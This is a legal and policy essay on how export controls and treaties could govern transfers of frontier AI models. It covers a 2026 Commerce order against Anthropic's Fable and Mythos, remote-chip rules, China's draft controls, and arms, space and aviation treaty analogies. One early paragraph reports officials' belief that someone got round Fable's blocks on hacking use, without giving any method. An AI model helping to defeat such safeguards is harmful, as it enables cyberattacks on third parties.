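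### The order of 12 June 2026

Thirteen months after BIS shelved Category 4E091, which would have controlled copies of AI models, the Commerce Department tried to control the use of models. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without a public rulemaking. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any country or to a foreign recipient anywhere. The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered foreign citizens working at Anthropic.

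Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm and could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Americans lost access too, although the letter did not prohibit serving them.

The dispute was about Fable's safeguards. Officials believed that someone had found a way round the blocks on using Fable for hacking. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the letter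 itself cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, sets out the two powers Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries. The second power fits the stated worry but not the breadth of the letter, since the section names countries such as China and Russia and the letter required a licence for every foreigner in the world.

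Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June its second letter let Anthropic give Mythos to "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The permission included the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it did not cover Fable. On 30 June Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

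In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to tell it of malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* reports that Commerce kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. These terms resemble the assurances that a supplier of missile parts gets from a buyer, except that here the supplier gave them to the government.

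In July, National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported that Mythos was still available only to approved US institutions, although Anthropic no longer needed a licence to sell it abroad. OpenAI had also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, without any published order. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, points out that the federal testing framework, which might explain who gets access to what, was still unpublished in October.

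### Whether access is an export

Anthropic's weights stayed on its servers in June. A customer in Canada sent a question and got an answer, and it is doubtful whether that is an export under American law.

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a 2016 rule added that merely potential access to technology does not "release" it. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote use, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The bill has not become law.

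Commerce could reply that access leads to copying. Foreign laboratories have distilled Anthropic's models, so on this view an API customer can copy much of the technology without having the weights. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software, which exists as source code that people write and object code that computers run. Showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. But the comparison applies only to users inside the country, because sending object code abroad is an export. Commerce would still have to show that a few ordinary answers amount to sending the model.

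A narrower theory applies the controls to a model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so Rozenshtein thinks a reply that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be an export. This is close to what worried officials. The theory would support a licence requirement for dangerous answers, but it would cover the whole model only if the filters that block such answers do not work, and the two sides disputed whether they did. Lutnick's letter also named the models and did not mention particular outputs.

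The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic had another defence, since section 734.7 excludes technology and software that a company has made available to the public. This defence seems weaker because Fable's users could buy answers but could not obtain the model, so Anthropic had arguably published nothing. It also fits awkwardly with the argument that customers never received the technology.

Under section 734.7, weights posted on the internet for anyone to take are "published", and published technology falls outside the regulations. Read literally, this has the strange result that a company in Anthropic's position, which may not let a Canadian lawyer ask its model a question, could put the whole model online without a licence from BIS. Commerce would surely resist that reading, and the government might use other powers, but nothing in the text clearly rules it out. There are good reasons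 for the exemption, since it protects free publication and a licence cannot call back what everyone already has. But those reasons depend on publication having already happened, and are much less convincing for a company still deciding whether to publish.

Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which makes a ruling on these questions less likely. The deemed-export part of the order also changed policy. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on AI and chips, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export rules because of the effect on American business.

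### Chips that somebody else uses

In November the Bureau of Industry and Security returned to remote access, but with a rule that applies to hardware. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and adds section 744.24 to the regulations. The section covers advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that serve companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

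Such companies need a licence once they have access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip capacity, at one data centre or several linked ones. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which at typical efficiency would need about fifteen years to train M. The threshold is therefore far below what a leading laboratory uses for training, and low enough to cover a company that serves a popular model to many customers. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

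Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the duty covers a change of use after the chips are sold, and binds whoever has them, even someone who took no part in the original export. For example, a data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips to serve local banks makes an in-country transfer if it starts renting them to a Chinese laboratory three years later, even though the chips stay where they are. The usual exception for foreign products with only a little American content does not apply.

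According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier making a sale that needs no licence must warn the buyer that a later switch to restricted customers will need one. The supplier must also find out whether the data centre checks who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not say, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping.

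The rule also covers intermediaries. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is needed when somebody uses the remote chips to train or supply models for restricted companies. A host that rents machines in Japan and sells API access to a firm in Shanghai may therefore need a licence, depending on the amount of computing involved. Neither the model's weights nor the nationality of whoever trained it affects this requirement.

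BIS had said for years that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that BIS can change this position without the Remote Access Security Act. Still, the rule has a stronger legal basis than the June letter, for which Commerce had to treat a conversation as an export. The chips covered by the rule did leave the United States, and export law has long been able to restrict what a foreign buyer does with American hardware.

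### China's draft

China's export catalogue already listed some AI. Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment* (2022) reports that in December 2022 the Ministry of Commerce proposed narrowing an entry on voice and other interface technology to products for Chinese and minority languages. Talks on export controls for the most advanced models began in June 2026, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies involved, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the strongest future models in China. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported in August that companies had warned that tighter controls would make it harder for them to compete abroad.

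On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters have to register listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

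A Chinese laboratory with a restricted model could therefore sell a German hospital access from servers in Shanghai without a licence, but would need one to put a copy on servers in Frankfurt. The hospital would probably prefer Frankfurt, since patients' data would stay in Europe. The Chinese government, however, keeps the weights within its reach and can cut off the hospital's access as long as the servers are in Shanghai.

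The draft seems to treat publication differently from American law. Its exemption covers what is already public, and the simplified procedure suggests that the first release of a restricted model would still be an export, though easier to license. If the ministry keeps that approach, Chinese officials will decide in advance whether a restricted model can be openly released, a step that American law does not have.

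### Which route counts as a transfer

| Regime | Sending a private copy of the weights abroad | Selling API access to foreigners | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 4E091 (January 2025; never enforced) | Licence for the most powerful closed models, with exceptions for allied countries | Not covered | Exempt |
| Order to Anthropic (12 to 30 June 2026) | Licence for Fable and Mythos | Licence for Fable and Mythos | Not mentioned; arguably outside the regulations |
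| US rule on remote use of chips (November 2026) | Not covered | Licence if enough chips serve Chinese or other restricted companies | Not covered as such |
| China's draft (October 2026) | Licence for restricted models | Not covered | Exempt if already public; otherwise simplified licence |

The American measures do not track how much control each route leaves with the developer. The June order applied to a company that could still cut off its customers, while no American measure clearly covers publishing weights, which permanently gives up that power. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks after publication if they act at the right chokepoints. Large computers are an obvious one, since somebody has to own the chips that run a popular model. The November rule uses that chokepoint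 against Chinese customers, whatever model they run.

In the main version of the invented case, A publishes M, and American export law then mostly stops applying to the weights. B needs no permission to download M or to send its own version to C, and A has no duty to find out where the copies went. A letter like the one to Anthropic would achieve little, because A has no access to withdraw.

If A keeps the weights and B fine-tunes M through A's API, the same letter would cut off B, C and D, because all three are foreign and A would need a licence to serve any of them. A might switch M off the day it got the letter, and the hospital would lose the tool its doctors were using. Neither C nor D would have broken a rule, but only A could negotiate with Commerce.

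Suppose next that A gives C a private copy. The January 2025 rule would have required a licence, since C is in Singapore, and another if C moved the copy to a country that the first licence did not cover. If an engineer at C from a third country had gained access to the weights, that could have counted as a deemed re-export. Now that category 4E091 is gone, A has to rely mainly on its contract with C to control such transfers, and A may not learn of a breach in time to act.

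C's duties come mainly from its chips. BIS now requires a licence for new advanced chips sent to five countries (Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil) unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. C is a Singaporean company, so its supplier must apply for one. Selling to the hospital in Germany does not trigger the remote-access rule. But if C's customers include Chinese companies that together use more than the threshold, C itself needs a licence, even for chips it bought years ago and although anyone in China can download M for free. If C was already serving those companies at that scale when the rule took effect, it has until 17 February 2027 to get the licence.

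## How treaties assign a transferred weapon, satellite or aircraft

An export licence comes from one government, which may struggle to enforce its conditions on a holder abroad. Treaties address this by having governments agree in advance which of them is responsible for a transferred item. No treaty in force does this for AI models, though drafts exist. States have made such rules for warships, nuclear weapons, satellites and leased airliners, and the rules differ widely.

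These treaties bind states, not companies. In the invented case, any obligations would therefore fall on the United States because of A, France because of B and Singapore because of C. Each government would then have to control its own company through national law.

### Control over nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I forbids them to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly, or to help any other state make or acquire them. Article II forbids the other members to receive the weapons or control over them, to make them, or to seek help in making them. If one of the five transfers a weapon to one of these members, both are in breach.

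The treaty defines neither "transfer" nor "control", and its members have argued for decades about whether NATO's nuclear sharing is legal. The United States stations nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American forces keep custody of them in peacetime, but allied crews train to use them and could receive authority to do so in a war. Every NATO member except France takes part in a group that discusses nuclear policy.

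NATO governments argue that a transfer happens only when a weapon moves to another state and control passes with it. On this reading, stationing weapons abroad is legal, and the treaty does not cover training or joint planning. The United States explained this to the Soviet Union in April 1967, adding that the treaty would no longer apply once there was a decision to go to war. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017), published by the French research institute Ifri, argues that the two powers worded the articles to be compatible with NATO's arrangements.

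Many other members read the treaty more strictly. Moving a bomb to Germany transfers it in an ordinary sense of the word, and allies who help decide nuclear policy have some control over the weapons. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, which campaigns for abolition, holds that all sharing arrangements conflict with both articles, including arrangements older than the treaty.

Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, concludes that the treaty's text, negotiating record and later practice do not settle the dispute over peacetime nuclear sharing. Even if the Soviet Union accepted the American interpretation by staying silent, some other negotiating states did not know of it. The United States published it eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed, and a Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had been unaware of it.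 This weakens Ifri's argument, because a private understanding between two states does not determine what a treaty means for the others.

Hood finds a clear answer only on wartime use. Nothing in the treaty suspends it during a war, though Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A member that handed a bomb to a German crew in wartime without first withdrawing would therefore breach the treaty. The unsettled part of the dispute has since helped Russia, which defended moving nuclear weapons to Belarus in 2023 by pointing to NATO's practice.

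If a treaty with the same wording covered powerful AI models, A's publication of M would break it on either reading, because B and C would each have the weights and could use them as they liked. France and Singapore would also be in breach if the treaty made them responsible for what their companies receive. But under the EU AI Act, B may download M freely and probably has no obligations for altering it.

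If A keeps the weights and sells access, NATO's interpretation would not count it as a transfer. But A has less control over M than American forces have over a bomb in Germany. A German crew needs permission before it can use the bomb, while A's servers answer C's requests automatically unless something blocks them. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on transfer*, a commentary on a later treaty that bans nuclear weapons and uses the same words about transfer, defines control as "the power to use" a weapon. By that definition, C and D have control over M for as long as A serves them, and the United States would be in breach of the earlier treaty. Unless a treaty on AI settles whether access counts as a transfer, its members could have the same long dispute that NATO and its critics have had over the bombs.

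### Warships and Trident missiles

A treaty that limits how many weapons each party may have also needs a rule on giving them away, or a state could hand its surplus to an ally outside the treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship fleets of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) records that the parties exchanged ratifications in August 1923.

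Article XVIII of the Washington Naval Treaty forbade the five powers to dispose of a warship "by gift, sale, or any mode of transfer" if it might then join a foreign navy. The ban also covered sales to countries outside the treaty, so once it took effect Britain could not have made a sale like that of the battleship HMS Canada back to Chile in 1920. Britain could still sell an old ship for scrap, since the ship would not join another navy. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, and the London Naval Treaty of that year kept almost the same ban but exempted auxiliary vessels.

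New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, set a similar rule for long-range nuclear forces. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces its text. Each side could have at most 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. A new missile became subject to the treaty when it first left the factory. Article XIII banned both sides from transferring arms covered by the treaty to third parties, but exempted "patterns of cooperation" that existed when they signed.

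On the American side, that exception covered only cooperation with Britain. The United States told Soviet negotiators in 1991 that the exception referred to the long practice of helping Britain maintain and modernise its nuclear force. American officials have always said that the exception's wording does not refer to a particular weapon, so it could also cover whatever missile replaced the current one.

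That missile is the Trident II D5. Under a 1963 sales agreement, amended for Trident in 1982, Britain "buys title to an agreed number of a shared stock" of the missiles, according to a minister in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Trident Missiles* (2026). A UK government factsheet calls this "mingled asset" ownership, and no particular missile belongs to Britain. The US Navy's depot at Kings Bay, Georgia, selects missiles at random for British submarines. Missiles did not count towards the American limit while a British submarine carried them, and Britain had no limit of its own because it was not a party to the treaty.

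The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor goes further, arguing that the supply breaches Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the United States provides the missiles and the warheads' re-entry vehicles, and the British warhead is based on an American design. This argument seems weak. By the Monitor's own definition, a transfer requires all of a weapon's key components, so supplying only a missile is at most assistance. The treaty forbids assistance only to states without nuclear weapons, and Britain already has them.

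New START's ban on transfers is no longer in force because the treaty has expired. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and offered in September 2025 to keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty ended. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards new limits. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the three could voluntarily observe New START's ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, though without a formal system for checking compliance.

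Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit how many models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP each could have. M would count towards the American limit. Under a ban like Article XVIII, A could not publish M, since a free download is plainly a "mode of transfer" and a foreign army might use the copy. A could still sell access through its API, and M would stay in the American count. New START also barred each side from basing its counted arms abroad. Under a similar rule for models, A could not run M in a data centre in Frankfurt for German customers, even if A kept full control of the machines.

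For B's version, as under California's law, the question would be whether B's compute counts alone or is added to A's. If the treaty counted only new training runs, B could produce a more capable model than M without anyone having to declare it.

An exception for existing cooperation could also become very broad. If A was already sending private copies to B when the treaty was signed, the United States could claim that its cooperation with France covered later models too. The British exception was tolerable because it concerned one country whose force both sides knew well. An AI treaty would do better to list the models and recipients it exempts.

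### Satellites sold in orbit

Space law holds the state that launched an object responsible for it, whoever controls it now. Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes that state liable for damage the object does to another state. *Outer Space Liability for Damages* notes that the article requires neither fault nor a wrongful act. The Liability Convention of 1972 expanded on the article, defining a "launching State" as one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility from which it is launched.

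Under the Liability Convention, a launching State is liable for damage its satellite causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if it took every care. It is liable for damage to another state's objects in space only if it was at fault. If a satellite has several launching States, the injured state can claim the full amount from any of them. The Convention has no provision that ends this liability when the satellite is sold, because a sale does not change who launched it.

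A British company had the television satellite BSB-1A launched from Florida in 1989 and sold it in 1993 to a Swedish company, which renamed it Sirius 1. Britain's register still listed it under the old name after Sweden had registered it under the new one. Britain and the United States were its launching States, so if it had damaged a house in Poland after the sale, Poland could have claimed the whole cost from either, even though a Swedish company controlled the satellite.

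It is less clear whether Sweden would also have been liable. Some space lawyers argue that a state becomes a launching State when it acquires a satellite, but the more natural reading is that a buyer cannot join a launch that has already happened. Sweden would still have had to supervise its company's activities in space under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. Registration does not settle Sweden's liability either. Under Article VIII, the state that registered an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, but *Spacecraft Satellites Space Objects* points out that the Liability Convention does not refer to the state of registry.

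The difficulty does not arise if the buyer's state took part in the launch. When Hong Kong returned to China in 1997, several satellites moved from the British register to the Chinese one. China had launched them, so it was already a launching State. *Transfer of Ownership In-Orbit* explains that this made the process easier and that both states remained jointly and severally liable.

Article V of the Convention lets states that take part in a joint launch agree on how to share the cost of compensation. A seller's state can make a similar agreement with a buyer's state, which might promise to reimburse whatever the seller's state has to pay. The injured state can still claim the full amount from the original launching State, and may have another state to claim from as well. In 2007 the UN General Assembly recommended that a state of registry report a satellite's new owner and the date of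 the change, but this is voluntary.

National law can make companies share the liability. Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986 requires operators to indemnify the government against claims, and a company needs the government's consent to transfer its licence. The government can therefore refuse a sale until the buyer's state agrees to share the risk. It is uncertain how well these arrangements would work after an accident. States have made only one claim under the Convention, after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million, but it had not sold the satellite, so the claim did not test how liability works after a transfer.

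If releasing M were treated like launching a satellite, the United States would be liable for the injury to D's patient, and Germany could claim compensation without proving that A was careless. This would hold whether A published the weights or sold access, because the release itself would create the liability. Singapore would owe nothing for C, because C resembles the buyer of a satellite. France would be liable only if the treaty counted a large alteration such as B's as a second launch. Space law has no such rule, presumably because few satellites change much after launch.

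The definition of a launching State would also cover governments that only provide facilities. If A had trained M in a rented data centre in Norway and the treaty counted training as part of the launch, Norway would be liable as well, which would give it a strong reason to ask what foreign companies train there.

The case for this rule is that the state best placed to check a model before release would pay if it failed to do so. But the rule gives Singapore no reason to make C stop a dangerous use, even though C can stop it and A cannot. A treaty based on the Liability Convention would also need a rule like Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, requiring each government to supervise the companies running models on its territory.

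### Leased aircraft

Aviation law lets responsibility for an aircraft move between states. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it, and only one state may register it at a time. That state certifies that the aircraft is safe to fly and licenses its crew. Leasing makes this awkward because if an Irish company leases an aircraft to an airline in Asia, Irish officials may have to supervise an aircraft they rarely see.

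Article 83 bis, adopted in 1980 and in force since 1997, lets an aircraft's state of registry transfer some or all of its duties in four areas to the state where the operator has its main place of business. The four areas are the rules of the air, radio licences, airworthiness certificates and crew licences. The two states must make an agreement, and the state of registry is then "relieved of responsibility" for the duties it has transferred. This changes which government oversees the aircraft, but does not decide who compensates passengers after a crash.

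Other countries need not recognise the arrangement until the states register the agreement with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and it is made public, or until one of them notifies those countries directly. The aircraft must also carry a certified summary of the agreement, so an inspector at a foreign airport can see which government to ask about the crew's licences and which about the aircraft's condition.

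Bermuda, a British territory, had an agreement with Russia that split responsibility for hundreds of aircraft that foreign companies leased to Russian airlines. Russia oversaw their operation, while Bermuda remained responsible for their airworthiness. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, sanctions cut off spare parts and made oversight difficult. Bermuda suspended their airworthiness certificates on 12 March, saying it could no longer be confident that the aircraft were safe.

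The system made clear which government was legally responsible for what, as intended. But Bermuda could not make anyone return the aircraft. Russia entered many of them on its own register, although the Convention forbids registration in two states, and Russian airlines kept flying them domestically.

This rule suits a private copy of M. If A delivered one to C, the United States and Singapore could agree that Singapore would check how C used it and report incidents, while the United States kept the duty to test the model. They could record the agreement on a public register that named M, the copy and C, so that German officials investigating the injury to D's patient would know whom to ask. If C moved the copy to Indonesia without permission, the register would be wrong, and the United States might be no more able to get the copy back than Bermuda was to recover its aircraft.

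B's alteration would need a separate rule, because Article 83 bis covers who operates an aircraft, not who redesigns it. Aviation authorities generally require a company that designs a major modification to get its own approval, called a supplemental type certificate in the United States. On that model, B would have to show a French regulator that its changes were safe before supplying the new version to C, however little compute the changes took.

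If A published M's weights, it would not know who was running M, so the United States could not name an operator or identify the state that should take on U.S. duties.

| Rule | A publishes M | A sells access through its API | A gives C a private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | United States in breach; France and Singapore too, if answerable for what B and C receive | No breach on NATO's reading; disputed on a stricter one | United States in breach; Singapore too, if answerable for what C receives |
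| Counted arms (Washington Naval Treaty, New START) | United States in breach | M stays in the American count; running it abroad might be a breach | United States in breach, unless an exception covers existing cooperation |
| Lasting origin (Liability Convention) | United States liable | United States liable | United States liable; Singapore can agree to share the cost |
| Registered agreement (Article 83 bis) | United States keeps every duty | United States keeps every duty, unless it agrees to pass some to Singapore | Singapore takes on the duties listed in the agreement |

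### Where the comparison fails

All four rules were developed for objects that can be in only one place. When the United States loads a Trident missile onto a British submarine, its own stock has one fewer. When A sends M to C, A still has M, and C can make as many copies as it has room to store. If M has a trillion parameters of one byte each, it takes up about a terabyte and fits on a single disk. A limit on the number of copies would restrict a holder very little, because the holder could exceed it in an afternoon without buying anything.

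Copying also removes the usual ways of ending a transfer. A lessor can take back an aircraft if the airline cooperates, and the parties to New START could inspect a missile's remains after its owner had destroyed it. But C can delete its copy of M in front of an inspector and still keep another. New START gave each missile a unique identifier so inspectors could tell them apart, but every exact copy of M would have the same identifier.

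A treaty could cover the machines that run a model more easily than the model itself, because chips cannot be copied. It could adapt New START's counting rules to large data centres, much as the American rule on remote access already counts chips for some customers. This would limit how much C can use M rather than whether C has it, and would do little about a model small enough to run on an ordinary office computer.

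The number of holders also differs. A satellite usually has one operator at a time, and an Article 83 bis agreement names particular aircraft. Even NATO's nuclear sharing involves only five host countries. A single upload can give M to thousands of people in a hundred countries on the same day, most of them unknown to A. An agreement between governments works only if both know that a transfer has taken place, and neither would know about these transfers.

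The space rule works best for unknown holders, because the injured state only has to identify where the object came from. But it would expose the United States to far more liability than it risks with a satellite. A satellite is one object that eventually falls out of orbit or stops working, while people could go on altering and running M for decades. The United States would be liable for harm done by versions it had never heard of, possibly including one whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed. Few governments would ratify such a rule without a cap, a time limit or an exception for large alterations, and each of these would leave some victims without a state to claim from.

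API access doesn't fit either, but for the opposite reason, because the supplier keeps more power than any of these treaties provides for. If the United States stopped helping Britain, the missiles already on British submarines would presumably keep working for some time. A, by contrast, can withdraw M from every customer at once, as Anthropic did with two models in June. It can also cut off C alone in seconds, restore its access the next day, or let it use M for only some purposes. But under an arms treaty, the question is normally whether a transfer has happened, and the answer is supposed to last.

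This power could support a rule that no arms treaty has needed, under which the state where the weights are stored stays responsible for the model's use abroad as long as its company can switch off access. The rule would also have to cover notice, since D's doctors might be relying on M when the United States ordered A to withdraw access. Withdrawing access ends only future use of M, so if C had spent the previous month distilling M's answers into its own model, that model would keep running in Singapore.

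## When a state answers for another's use of what it supplied

No treaty assigns responsibility for a transferred AI model to a particular state, but general rules determine when a state is responsible for breaking international law. The standard statement of these rules is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a panel of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law, which binds every state.

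A state is responsible if an act counts as its own and breaches an obligation it owes. The injury to D's patient is mainly a matter for civil courts, because a hospital's mistake does not normally breach an obligation between states. But suppose C also sells access to E, the army of a fifth country. E uses B's version of M to choose bombing targets, and its strikes unlawfully kill civilians.

### Whose act it was

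Under Article 4, anything a state's organs do in their official capacity is an act of that state. An army is an organ, so E's country is responsible for the strikes, even though an American company trained the model, a French one altered it and a Singaporean one ran it. The state remains responsible under Article 7 even if its soldiers exceeded their orders.

Article 8 covers people who are not part of the state but act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, set a demanding test for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that financing, organising, training and equipping the contras, choosing some of their targets and planning their operations did not make the contras' crimes acts of the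 United States. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the crimes took place.

The United States still lost on most points, because arming and training the rebels was itself an unlawful intervention and an unlawful use of force. The judges also held it responsible for the mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours, because the people who laid them were paid by the United States and acting on its direct instructions. A supplier state can therefore be responsible for the supply without being responsible for everything the recipient does.

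The Court confirmed the test in the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment of 2007. Bosnian Serb forces had murdered more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995, and Serbia had armed and financed those forces and paid many of their officers. The judges found that the forces did not depend on Serbia so completely that they were in effect one of its organs, and that Serbia had not directed the massacre. They also rejected a looser test of "overall control", which a UN criminal tribunal had used in an earlier case, because it would make states responsible for too much that they had not done.

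By these standards, the United States does not control E's strikes merely because an American company trained M. Even if American officials had given M to E, paid for the computing and fine-tuned the model to recognise tanks, E would still have conducted its own operation.

AI agents complicate this because the supplier's own machines may carry out the operation. If the US military ran M as an agent and attacked a power grid at E's request, the attack would be an American act under Article 4. If A, a private company, ran the agent on E's instructions, the attack would be an act of E's country under Article 8. A's own government would be responsible only if it had also directed the attack or failed in some duty of its own.

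### Help given with knowledge

Article 16 makes a state responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. The second condition is easily met here, since the ban on attacking civilians binds every state. The Commission's commentary adds that the state must give the aid in order to facilitate the wrongful act. Lawyers disagree about whether this requires a shared purpose or only near-certainty about what will happen.

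In the Bosnian case, the Court found that Serbia was not complicit in the genocide, because nobody had proved that its leaders knew of the plan when they supplied the aid. But it found that Serbia had breached a separate duty in the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide. That duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, and it requires the state to use whatever influence it has. Serbia had a great deal of influence but did nothing to prevent the massacre. The judges awarded no compensation because they could not say that Serbia's efforts would have prevented it. They also said they were not setting a general rule for other treaties.

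For AI, a state's knowledge and influence both depend on how the model was supplied. A government that hosts M for an ally can read the requests and stop answering them, so it may acquire the knowledge that Article 16 requires, and it has influence to use if it learns of a risk of genocide. A government whose company published M has no such influence, because it cannot withdraw the model, and it would have to learn of the misuse in some other way.

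### Arms exports and *Nicaragua v. Germany*

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires governments to consider misuse before they approve an export. Article 6 forbids a state from authorising a transfer if it knows that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Otherwise, Article 7 requires the state to assess the risk that the arms would contribute to serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, and to refuse the export if the risk remains overriding after precautions.

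The treaty covers listed conventional arms, such as tanks, missiles and rifles, and their ammunition, parts and components. Boutin writes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that military AI usable in weapons arguably falls within the treaty. That is plausible for targeting software built for a particular missile, but hard to accept for a general-purpose model such as M, because Article 4 covers parts only if they are exported in a form that allows someone to assemble the weapon. France has joined the treaty, so a French targeting model might need this assessment. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

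The ICJ may soon have to decide how far a supplier's duties extend. Nicaragua sued Germany in March 2024 over its support for Israel's war in Gaza. According to JURIST's *ICJ declines to halt German military aid to Israel* (2024), Nicaragua alleged that Germany had authorised about €326 million of military exports in 2023, knowing that Israel would use the equipment in serious breaches of international law. Michigan Public's *A top U.N. court won't order Germany to halt weapons exports* (2024) reports that the judges refused an emergency order by 15 votes to 1. Germany had told them that the value of the exports it approved had fallen sharply since October 2023. The judges still reminded all states of their duties when they send arms to a country at war.

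Germany wants the Court to dismiss the case without considering whether the exports were lawful. At hearings in September 2026 its lawyers argued that the two countries had no dispute when Nicaragua sued, and that claims under the Geneva Conventions fall outside the Court's jurisdiction. According to Yeni Şafak's *Germany challenges ICJ jurisdiction in Nicaragua genocide case*, they also argued that the judges cannot decide whether Germany helped Israel break the law without first judging Israel, which has not consented to the case. Reuters' *Nicaragua maintains German arms exports to Israel violate international law* reports that Nicaragua replied that Germany should have known of a "serious risk" of genocide. This argument relies on the Bosnian judgment's standard for prevention, which is easier to meet than the one for complicity.

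Reuters' *Germany asks UN top court to throw out Israel arms export case* reported that a ruling on the objections was expected before the end of 2026, but none had appeared by early December. If the case goes ahead, a final judgment is still years away. Nicaragua's claim builds on South Africa's genocide case against Israel, which is not due for a full hearing until late 2029.

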